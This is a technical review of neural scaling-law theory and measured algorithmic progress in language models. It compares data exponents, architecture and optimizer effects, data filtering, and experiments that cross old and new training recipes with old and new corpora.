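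*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network starts learning each skill when it finishes the previous one. In this model, the exponents for training steps and model size are equal.

Evidence for quanta in real language models is suggestive at best. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped those whose prediction seemed to depend on the same parts of the network. Many groups reflected a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. If these groups are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank at a slope of 1.08. The measured slope was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Slopes within 0.2 of the measured value correspond to data exponents from about 0.04 to 0.31, so the result is a weak test of the theory.

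Wang's finding that the loss on individual tokens drops in steps also fits the idea of separate skills. But Michaud and colleagues found that most tokens improve at several model sizes, so each token would have to depend on several skills. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

In the original model, the number of skills a model learns depends on whichever is scarcer, data or parameters. The Chinchilla formula instead sums two penalties, one for limited data and one for limited parameters. Michaud developed the skill-learning view further in 2026, and that view motivated SoftQ, the formula that Xu and colleagues fitted to models trained on repeated text.

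### How well the method fits the target

Kernel regression gives the clearest case of an algorithm changing the exponent. It predicts the answer for a new example from the answers to similar training examples, using a fixed rule called the kernel to measure similarity. This is equivalent to linear regression on a fixed list of features, ordered from the most heavily weighted by the kernel to the least.

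In the simplest case, without noise, D examples are enough to learn roughly the first D features. The remaining error comes from the target's dependence on later features. If the k-th feature accounts for a share of the target proportional to 1/k^(1+b), that error falls as 1/D^b, provided the kernel's weights fall quickly enough. The exponent b is large when the target depends mostly on the first features.

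Changing the kernel changes the list, and so can change the exponent. Suppose that, on the same task and data, one kernel gives b = 0.5 and a better-matched one gives b = 1, with both errors equal to 1 at D = 1. Reaching an error of 1% takes 10,000 examples with the first kernel and 100 with the second, a data multiplier of 100. Reaching 0.1% takes 1,000,000 examples with the first and 1,000 with the second, so the multiplier grows to 1,000.

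It is unclear how far the kernel result applies to language models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) object in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that a kernel's features are fixed in advance, while a language model learns features of grammar and meaning during training. The kernel result therefore proves that an algorithm can change the exponent, but not that any particular improvement to transformers has done so.

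*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the kernel and quanta explanations both derive the power law in the loss from a power law in the structure of the data. A power law in the data may not be necessary, however. Cagnetta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Barkeshli and colleagues, who observed power-law scaling on synthetic data with no explicit power law, such as random walks on graphs.

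### Predicting the exponent from text

Until recently, no theory could predict a language model's data exponent from the text it was trained on. Cagnetta and colleagues predict it from two measurable properties of text, assuming that more data helps mainly by letting the model use more of the preceding context.

The first property is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. Call the strength of the link n^(−c) for tokens n apart. Random noise in an estimate from D tokens is about D^(−1/2), so a link is detectable only if it is stronger than that. Setting the two equal gives the longest usable context:

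n* = D^(1/(2c))

The other property is how much context helps prediction. If the best possible loss with n preceding tokens approaches its floor as n^(−g), then putting n* in place of n gives

L − E ∝ 1 / D^(g/(2c))

On TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, c was 0.88 and g was 0.325. At those values, a tenfold longer usable context requires about 58 times as much text and reduces the excess loss by a little over half.

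| Corpus | g | c | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers on different amounts of each corpus. The measured exponents matched the predictions within the uncertainties for fits covering up to 10 of the first 12 data points on TinyStories and all 8 on WikiText. The theory also predicts how much data a model needs before it benefits from context of a given length. When rescaled by the predicted amounts, the loss curves for different context lengths fell roughly onto a single curve.

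This is the strongest quantitative success any of the theories has had, but the test is fairly loose, because the WikiText prediction allows for halving the loss to take anywhere from 65 to about 390 times as much text. The estimate of g is also not fully independent of the results, because it comes from the losses of models trained on the same corpus. Other kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that g describes the text and not just the transformer.

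The predicted exponents are lower than the 0.24 to 0.37 measured in larger studies, but the two sets are not directly comparable. Although the theory describes loss above a floor, Cagnetta and colleagues fitted g and the main learning curves to the raw loss. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted the raw loss when they found an exponent of 0.095.

Their largest training sets let the models use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. On WikiText, the link between tokens weakens at a different rate once they are more than about 32 tokens apart. If the theory is right, the slope on WikiText should change when the usable context grows past that length, so a prediction that is correct for small runs might not hold for large ones.

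*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank, and derives a power law for how vocabulary grows with text length. By also assuming that the text's total information grows in a similar way, it derives a power law for loss. It leaves the exponents' numerical values to future work.

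### Can an algorithm beat the predicted exponent?

The formula g/(2c) has no term for the algorithm, but it holds only for models that quickly learn to make good use of context. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this condition for a small transformer with contexts of up to 12 tokens. The loss at each context length approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell, as the theory requires.

They expect kernel methods and shallow networks to fail this condition and have much smaller exponents. Many deep architectures might meet it, in which case they would share one exponent on a given corpus and differ only in their coefficients. Moving from a shallow method to a deep one would then steepen the curve, while later refinements would only shift it.

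Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of architectures partly fits this pattern. They found different compute exponents for LSTMs and transformers, but little difference between older and newer transformers. However, a compute exponent combines the effects of data and model size, so a difference in compute exponents doesn't show that the data exponent changed.

The predicted exponent is not a proven limit, although it seems unlikely that a model could learn from context so distant that noise hides the links between individual tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues describe an artificial language on which convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, do better than the theory predicts. Transformers trained on the same language follow the theory. It is not known whether any architecture has a similar advantage on real text.

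### Selecting the data

Choosing better training examples can also steepen the curve. In the skills example above, about 100 million of the 260 million examples exercise the most common skill, although 100 are enough for the model to learn it. Keeping just 100 examples of each of the 10,000 skills would cut the training set to one million. The number of skills learned would then be proportional to the number of examples, and the data exponent would rise from one third to one half.

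Sorscher and colleagues (2022) showed that choosing which examples to train on can, in theory, make error fall faster than any power law. In the simple classifier they analyzed, randomly chosen examples become less informative as the classifier improves, because it already gets most of them right. If the developer keeps only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes, and selects more strictly as the pool of examples grows, each one remains informative. The error can then fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. When data is scarce, it is better to keep the easy examples, far from the boundary.

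In experiments, image classifiers trained on selected subsets of three standard datasets improved faster than a power law, but the results depended heavily on the method used to rank the examples. Most of the ten ranking methods compared worked poorly on ImageNet, the largest of the datasets, and the best existing ones needed a lot of computation and a label for every image. A new method that needed less computation and no labels performed about as well as the best existing ones.

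Later tests on larger models found useful but smaller gains. Tirumala and colleagues (2023) removed near-duplicates and overly typical documents from web text, and reported an efficiency gain of about 20% for a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. That gain shifts the curve slightly but doesn't show that the slope changed. Goyal and colleagues (2024), who studied models trained on images with captions, found that a strictly filtered dataset loses value as the model repeats it. With enough compute, adding new, lower-quality examples worked better than repeating the filtered ones.

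Selection reduces the number of examples a model trains on, but not the number a developer has to collect. In the skills example, the developer still needs about 260 million raw examples to find 100 that exercise the rarest skill. A steep curve for selected data therefore overstates how quickly performance would improve with more raw text.

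## Side-by-side tests of old and new algorithms

The most direct test of whether better algorithms steepen the curve is to train an old and a new method on the same corpus at several scales and compare the slopes. Most experiments of this kind have found parallel curves. The clearest exception is the switch from LSTMs to transformers, though researchers plotted loss against compute instead of data in that comparison.

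### Parallel curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) ran an early large test in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, using roughly 50 years of GPU time. They divided each training set into random subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the best model size for each subset. Their curves resemble the unlimited-compute curve because they did not fix the model size or the compute.

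| Task | Training data | Methods | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | up to 4.5 million sentence pairs | LSTM with attention | 0.128 |
| Predicting words | 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word Dataset | two LSTMs and a recurrent highway network | 0.066 for all three |
| Predicting characters | 0.01% to 4% of the same dataset | one network with two optimizers | 0.094 and 0.095 |
| Classifying images | 1 to 800 images for each of 1,000 classes | residual networks | 0.31 |
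| Recognizing speech | up to 11,940 hours | two different speech models | 0.30 for both |

Three of the five tasks compared methods, and the curves were parallel in all three. For word prediction, a four-layer LSTM did about 1.5% worse than a two-layer one, so it would need about 1.25 times as much text to match it. For character prediction, replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, lowered the loss by about 5%. Because the curve is so flat, that improvement is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much data. If the tiny difference between the two exponents is real, this multiplier would grow by only about 12% over the range tested.

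Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones. However, none of their models was a transformer. They also tuned a language model more when its results drifted off the trend line, which partly explains why the curves are straight.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, reached the same conclusion for English-to-German translation, with up to 512 million sentence pairs. They compared three models of about 300 million parameters. One was a standard translation transformer, with an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. Another had an LSTM as its decoder, and the last was a decoder-only transformer like GPT. They fitted each with

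L(D) = k × (1/D + m)^p

where D is in millions of sentence pairs, k sets the height and m reflects the limited size of the model. While D is small, the loss falls as D^(−p). Once D is well above 1/m, the model is too small to benefit much from more data.

Bansal and colleagues fitted all three models with a single exponent, p = 0.285. The good fit shows that a common slope is adequate, but small differences could have gone unnoticed. When data is the main limit, the model with the LSTM decoder needs only 8% more data than the standard transformer, which needs 33% more than the decoder-only model. But the limit m is higher for the decoder-only model, so its fitted curve crosses the standard transformer's at about 9 million sentence pairs, and beyond that the standard transformer is better. A constant multiplier therefore describes only the lower part of the range.

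One change to the corpus did alter the exponent, which fell from 0.27 to 0.20 when a machine translation system produced the English half of each sentence pair. Using a larger translation system lowered the curve but didn't restore the exponent. Filtering a noisy web corpus helped as much as having 1.5 to 1.8 times as much data, and left the exponent unchanged.

### Speech models with different slopes

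In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and transformers to predict upcoming sound, using audio from a 23,000-hour collection of voice commands. LSTMs were better at small sizes, but transformers improved faster as training compute (C) grew. Both architectures approached the same minimum loss, and the excess above it fell as C^(−0.167) for LSTMs and C^(−0.197) for transformers. Halving that excess took 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times as much with a transformer.

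This result is compatible with the parallel curves, because neither of the earlier studies compared a pure LSTM with a transformer. The axes also differ. In the Chinchilla formula, the excess loss at the best split of compute is

L − E ∝ 1 / C^(αβ/(α+β))

A higher α therefore steepens the compute curve even if the data exponent β stays the same. Droppo and Elibol fitted a data curve only for transformers, so we can't tell from their results which exponent changed.

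### LSTMs and transformers on web text

Gundlach and colleagues made the same comparison for language, hoping to explain an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a filtered web corpus, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They also trained an old-style transformer by reversing four later changes, which were to the activation function, the normalization that keeps values in a steady range, how word order is encoded, and the learning-rate schedule.

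After subtracting a loss floor of 1.9 nats, the measured compute exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the old-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. Both losses are very high by current standards. Even 4.4 nats corresponds to a typical probability of only about 1% for the right token.

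With these exponents, the LSTM's disadvantage grows about 15-fold for every thousandfold increase in the transformer's compute, while the gap between the two transformers grows only about 1.4-fold. In a separate test, Adam and plain gradient descent also had similar slopes, although training was less stable with gradient descent. The four later refinements and the choice of optimizer thus had little effect on the slope, unlike the earlier switch from LSTMs to transformers.

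### A growing gain without a new exponent

Replacing Kaplan's allocation rule with Chinchilla's also yields a gain that grows with scale, but it doesn't change α or β. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the published Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule. Under that rule, the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27, so the data penalty falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or C^(−0.076). With the best split between parameters and tokens, the excess loss falls about twice as fast, as C^(−0.154). At large scale, the saving therefore grows roughly as the square root of compute.

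The table applies their formulas to four compute budgets.

| Training compute (operations) | Compute multiplier from the new rule | Tokens under the old rule | Tokens under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 | 1.8 billion | 0.6 billion |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 | 6 billion | 7 billion |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 | 22 billion | 91 billion |
| 10²³ | 7.3 | 75 billion | 1.1 trillion |

The two rules nearly agree at 10¹⁹ operations, so an experiment at that scale would show no benefit from switching. At 10²³ operations, a developer who switched could match the old rule's loss with about a seventh of the compute but would need about five times as much text. The saving is uncertain, partly because the calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted, compute at 10²³ operations falls by a factor of about 3.9 instead of about seven. It is also unclear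 how many developers followed the old rule.

### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues also measured improvements one at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The largest gain was a compute multiplier of 1.87, from normalizing values before each layer instead of after it. The Adam optimizer gave 1.67, rotary encoding of word order 1.44 and a newer activation function 1.17. Learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The separate gains, including the one from LSTM to transformer, multiply to 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component may do more harm in a modern model than it did alongside other old components, which would make each replacement look too valuable.

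The size of this shortfall is uncertain. Nearly all of it comes from the four refinements to the transformer, which should together give a multiplier of 3.55 but gave only 1.33 on the fitted curves. Individual training runs gave 2.7. The fitted curves are less reliable here because they use only results from 10¹⁶ operations upward, and the modern transformer reaches 5.3 nats at about 10¹⁵, so its curve has to be extrapolated.

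In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) combined layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing the same attention, in somewhat larger models. They found that the combined gain was almost the product of the separate gains. It was 3.5-fold in a model with about 50 million parameters, compared with a predicted 3.6-fold, and 1.8-fold in a model with about 110 million, compared with a predicted 1.9-fold.

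The same experiment was meant to separate gains that hold at every scale from gains that appear only with more compute. Sanderson and colleagues had put these three improvements in the first group, yet their combined gain fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two forms of attention designed to use fewer resources, which they had put in the second group, improved from a multiplier of 0.67 to 0.93 and from 0.52 to 0.96, but neither beat the baseline. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially because all runs stopped after 50,000 steps and the larger model normally needs about 600,000 to converge.

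To estimate the total gain by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for typical compute that year. Moving from LSTMs to transformers under Kaplan's rule gives a factor of 352, and switching to Chinchilla's rule gives a further factor of 3.7. All other improvements together give a factor of 2.6, mostly from a literature estimate of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which brings the total to about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues used logarithms to calculate each one's share. The first two gains, which grow with scale, make up 88% of the reconstructed total.

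The 88% comes from one comparison, between LSTMs and transformers that already used the newer allocation rule. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to divide the measured gap into a part due to architecture and a part due to allocation. A different estimate of the reallocation gain would change the division but not the total, so the 88% depends mainly on the difference between two measured slopes, 0.067 and 0.089.

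### Weaknesses of the extrapolation

The largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations (C ≈ 6ND). The fits therefore cover little more than a tenfold range of compute, and extrapolating to 2023 extends them by a factor of about 65,000. The stricter threshold of 4.4 nats also appears to lie beyond the LSTM data, because the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ operations, where the fitted curve gives a loss of about 4.8.

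Small errors in the slopes matter a lot over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, which is more than the 22,000 they wanted to explain. In both cases, most of the gain still came from the two changes that grow with scale. The statistical error of the LSTM exponent is only about 0.001, but that doesn't include errors from poor tuning, which the researchers consider a bigger risk.

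The LSTM baseline may have been at a disadvantage. It grew wider from run to run but always had one layer, while the transformers gained layers as they grew. In the largest LSTM, the embedding table takes up 19.3 million (50,257 tokens × a width of 384) of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer has about 16 million parameters outside its embedding table. Gundlach and colleagues also tested two-layer LSTMs, which were worse at every size and had a flatter slope. They acknowledge that there is little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and that an extensive search for better settings might narrow the gap.

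They deliberately left out later versions of the LSTM to represent practice before the transformer. One of those versions is xLSTM, which *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares with transformers over 672 training runs and describes as competitive. The flat slope is therefore evidence about the LSTMs of the 2010s and doesn't show that recurrent networks in general scale poorly.

### How the baseline determines the rate of progress

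The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline because some gains grow with compute. In the example from Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over LSTMs grows every year, even though nobody invents anything after the first year, because compute keeps increasing and mixture-of-experts models improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. A rapid historical trend measured against LSTMs therefore gives no reason to expect that the next algorithm will improve on today's models.

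The performance target has a similar effect. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that an earlier estimate of progress in image recognition could vary about tenfold depending on the accuracy required. If the target is easy, an old model can reach it with a modest increase in compute, so the new algorithm appears to save little. As the target gets harder, the old model needs far more compute, so the new algorithm's apparent savings grow.

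### Converting the results to data

Under the square-root rule, the LSTM's 7.9-fold and 29-fold compute disadvantages would become data multipliers of 2.8 and 5.4. This conversion requires the best ratio of tokens to parameters to be constant and the same for both architectures, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. They trained every model in the scaling comparison on up to 40 tokens per parameter.

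The measured slopes are also consistent with both architectures having the same data exponent. If the parameter exponent α and the data exponent β are both 0.186, the compute exponent is 0.093, as for the modern transformer. Lowering only α, to about 0.105, gives 0.067, as for the LSTM. The LSTM would then gain less from additional parameters than the transformer but improve at the same rate with additional text. With plentiful compute and scarce text, its disadvantage could stay constant as the corpus grew, or even disappear.

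Experiments that vary model size and data separately could resolve this, but the exponents are hard to measure. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimizers, at 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. Fitting the Chinchilla formula separately for each optimizer gave a data exponent of 0.38 for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and 0.24 to 0.27 for the four newer optimizers. This gap does not show that AdamW learns faster from additional data, because leaving out a single run could shift the coefficient and the exponent together while barely changing the fitted curve. The estimated loss floors also ranged from 1.80 to 2.11 nats.

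Volkova and colleagues therefore gave all five optimizers the same exponents and floor, and let each multiply the effective amount of data and the effective number of parameters by a constant. This formula predicted larger runs much better than the separate fits did. That supports parallel curves, although a formula with shared exponents cannot show a change in slope. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that the data savings from better optimizers shrink as models grow. A multiplier measured on small models may overstate the savings on large ones.

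Some evidence suggests that optimizers can change the slope of a scaling curve. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) found exponents of 0.12 for plain gradient descent and 0.31 for natural gradient, a more elaborate method. However, these exponents concern model size and come from a simplified regression problem with fixed random features. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the difference carries over to large language models. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues instead that exponents are largely fixed and algorithms change the coefficients. It cites Muon, a newer optimizer that appears to be faster than Adam by a constant factor at a similar exponent.

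The largest direct comparison of data use involves two models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with a modern type of recurrent layer and trained the resulting hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer tokens, a data multiplier of about 1.5. It matched Olmo 3's score on the MMLU knowledge test with 49% fewer, a multiplier of about 2. In smaller matched runs, the hybrid had a lower data coefficient B, but its exponents were statistically indistinguishable from the transformer's.

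The two large runs were not perfectly matched, since Merrill and colleagues made small changes to the settings and the hybrid had 7.0 billion parameters while the original had 6.8 billion. The data saving also varied by task. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid scored 3.7 points higher than the original in mathematics but 2.5 points lower on code, so it had not yet saved any data on code.

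## Retraining past recipes on past datasets

Developers have changed both their training datasets and their training recipes. To find out how much each change contributed to performance, researchers have recreated old recipes and used them to train models on both old and new data.

### Reruns of early image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained successive image networks on ImageNet and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes over the images and used half as many operations per pass.

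The factor of 22 is a reduction in passes over the training set. AlexNet trained for 90 passes, and its 2019 successor, EfficientNet-b0, matched it after about four. Every network had the full training set, so EfficientNet-b0 might still have needed all the distinct images. The factor also depends on where the old run ends. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and ending its run there lowers the total saving from 44-fold to 30-fold. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule, a small adjustment, often raised a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

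A 2022 rerun by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives clearer evidence about data. He rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits, improved the recipe without changing the number of training images, and then added more images. He believes the original 7,291 images are lost, so he took the same number from MNIST, a larger collection of digits, and shrank them to the original 16 by 16 pixels. The rebuilt network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in 1989.

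| Recipe | Training images | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 recipe, rebuilt | 7,291 | 82 |
| with a modern loss function | 7,291 | 87 |
| and the AdamW optimizer | 7,291 | 72 |
| and slightly shifted copies of the images | 7,291 | 43 |
| and dropout, with a simpler activation function | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 recipe | 50,000 | 54 |
| all the changes together | 50,000 | 24 |

The modern recipe removed 61% of the errors without any new images, while training the old recipe on about seven times as many images removed only 34%. The data multiplier is therefore above 7 for this task. A power law through the old recipe's two points would put it at around 80, but that is a guess based on a few dozen errors. The saving in data required more compute, since the final recipe took almost four times as long to train.

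Language models probably have less to gain from changes of this kind. The 1989 network made 23 passes over a tiny dataset and overfitted it, and most of Karpathy's improvements reduce overfitting. Dropout, for example, does this by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. The largest gain came from shifting the images by up to one pixel, which creates new training examples from old ones. A language model trained on each token only once has much less overfitting to reduce.

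### Crossing recipes with corpora

Patel and Han ran the language-model version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 (GPT-2 and OpenWebText) to 2025 (OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb), they chose one openly published recipe and one public corpus, then trained models using recipes and corpora from different years. Between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, developers changed the optimizer, the encoding of word order, the normalization, the activation function, the initial parameter values and the learning-rate schedule.

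Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, the largest about a 60,000th of Chinchilla's. At each budget, they varied the split between model size and data and picked the model with the lowest loss on held-out text from its training corpus. Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

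The compute multiplier is the budget used with the older recipe or corpus divided by the smallest budget at which the newer one reached the same score. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better corpora gave a multiplier of 12.0, or about 1.51-fold a year, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7, or about 1.24-fold a year.

The uncertainty in the recipe figure is probably larger than its published margin of error. Patel and Han searched for good learning rates with three model sizes and two ratios of tokens to parameters, then used a fitted formula to extend the results to other runs. For OLMo-2, they used the learning rates that its developers had published for small models. If an old recipe's settings were slightly poor, the newer one would look better than it is. Also, the newer NeoX recipe beat GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets but did worse at 10¹⁹, which Patel and Han think may be noise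 in the benchmark.

### Why the separate gains do not multiply

Multiplying the two figures gives a joint saving of about 44-fold. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair, they found a saving of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The range within one standard deviation is 11-fold to 20-fold, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

This seems to conflict with another of their results. They trained a model on each of the 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations, and modeled each score as an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus. This sum explained 88% of the variance, so a better recipe raised the score by roughly the same number of points whatever the corpus.

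The two results are compatible because points and compute multipliers measure different distances. The grid compares the heights of the curves at one compute budget. A compute multiplier is the horizontal distance between two curves, so it also depends on how steep they are. Suppose that ten times more compute adds 4 points on the old corpus and 8 on the new one, and that a better recipe adds 2.25 points on both. The recipe is then equivalent to 3.7 times the compute on the old corpus (10^(2.25/4)), but only 1.9 times on the new one (10^(2.25/8)). The effects on the score add up, yet the joint compute saving is 12 × 1.9, or about 23 times.

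The joint saving is smaller still if the better recipe adds fewer points at low compute budgets. The 2025 corpus alone cuts the compute needed to reach the 2019 score to a twelfth, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the joint saving depends on how much the recipe helps at that scale. Recipes and corpora may also interact. Any interactions fall within the remaining 12% of the variance, but they can't be separated from noise because each combination in the grid had only one run.

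When the multipliers for the corpus and the recipe are both measured from the 2019 pair, each change's share of the total saving depends on which is made first. Upgrading the corpus first saves a factor of 12 and leaves only 1.25 for the recipe, whereas upgrading the recipe first saves a factor of 3.7 and leaves about 4 for the corpus. On a logarithmic scale, the corpus accounts for between half and nine tenths of the saving, so it is at least as important as the recipe in either order. Because the shares vary with the order, the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is not a fixed division of the total.

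### Converting the gains to tokens

The square root of each of these compute multipliers gives the corresponding data multiplier. The table assumes 20 training tokens per parameter before and after each change, so a training run of 10¹⁹ operations uses about 5.8 billion tokens.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Data multiplier | Tokens needed for the 2019 score |
|---|---|---|---|
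| Recipe | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.0 billion |
| Corpus | 12.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 billion |
| Both | 15 | 3.9 | 1.5 billion |

The true data multiplier for the corpus could be from 1 to 12, depending on how the saving splits between tokens and model size. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. If they are right, part of the saving is in model size, and the square-root rule may overstate the saving in tokens.

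These token counts also refer to filtered text. If a filter keeps a tenth of the raw text and cuts the tokens needed by a factor of 3.5, the developer has to collect nearly three times as much raw text as before. Better filtering can therefore shorten a training run but require more web pages.

The experiment captures almost none of the benefit of the newer corpora's larger size. OpenWebText has 9 billion tokens, enough for a run of 5.8 billion tokens without repetition. A model trained on as much text as Chinchilla would have to repeat OpenWebText about 150 times. For large runs, the most valuable property of the newer corpora may be their size.

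### Gains from filtering

DataComp-LM, a benchmark that Jeffrey Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests filtering more directly. The organizers fix the training recipe, and participants compete to choose the best text from a huge web scrape. To build their own best corpus, the organizers used a simple classifier to rank documents by their resemblance to examples of good text, and kept only the top tenth of those that had survived earlier cleaning. Many of the examples were answers to instructions or posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

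A model with 7 billion parameters scored 64% on the MMLU knowledge test after training on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this corpus. Li and colleagues found that it scored 6.6 points higher than MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with openly released training data, and used 40% less compute. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train. The models differed in recipe as well as corpus, so filtering can't account for all of the differences. The filter also favored explanatory text, which is likely to help on a knowledge test.

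Developers of later corpora have built on this approach. UltraFineWeb, the 2025 corpus in Patel and Han's experiment, was filtered with a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model's performance. The factor of 12 measures the combined benefit of such filtering and better text extraction from web pages, relative to a corpus selected by Reddit votes.

Most of the corpora that Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers can't improve a fixed archive indefinitely by discarding more of it. Very strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model must train on it dozens of times, which Patel and Han say works worse than training on a larger corpus of lower average quality. They did not test synthetic data, which might extend the supply of training text.

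### Two accounts of past progress

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed a very similar experiment and bet that most of the gains would come from the datasets. He argues that forecasters should count data separately from compute and algorithms. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 model, which he says performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having a practically identical architecture and training setup. He attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger dataset that much more closely fits the tasks developers care about.

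Millidge bases this on experience in the field and offers little detailed evidence. He makes an exception for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which he regards as a major algorithmic advance, though one that depends heavily on data. He also sees signs that new architectures and optimizers have recently begun to contribute more.

Under Millidge's definition of quality, any data multiplier depends on the test. Qwen3's developers trained it on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, the kinds of material that benchmarks cover. Millidge expects Llama 2 to beat it on obscure forum posts from 2008. Patel and Han's experiment clearly shows the same effect, as the Pile did much worse on OLMES than OpenWebText despite being newer and more varied. The Pile includes medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, which probably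 help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test could easily have ranked the two corpora the other way round.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates the gains by type. He credits the transformer with a large gain that grows with scale, and estimates that other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 together give less than a tenfold gain. That includes a factor of two or three from mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 from five refinements that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and two from tricks they did not test. Byrnes counts better data, methods for handling long contexts, and engineering that makes better use of the hardware separately.

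Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a small language model built by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks taken from DataComp-LM. By Karpathy's figures, GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could come from multiplying factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data.

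Byrnes chose these four numbers to multiply to 600. They show that his account is possible, but other divisions would fit just as well. His factors for data and learning algorithms are broadly similar to the 12.0 and 3.7 that Patel and Han measured. Their measurements support his ranking of the two, though they involved much less compute than GPT-2 and different tests. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models and didn't check the nanochat figures in detail. A cheap, direct test would be to run nanochat's training recipe on a copy of GPT-2's corpus, which would show how much nanochat's score depends on the newer text.

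### Disputes about the evidence

One reader of Byrnes's post offered a counterexample. Two model families from 2023 matched the score of Google DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with about a tenth of the compute. The reader saw this as a large gain from algorithms and training methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's corpus contained about 20 times as much text from books as the newer models' corpora. Both explanations fit the scores, and choosing between them would require training one recipe on the other's corpus.

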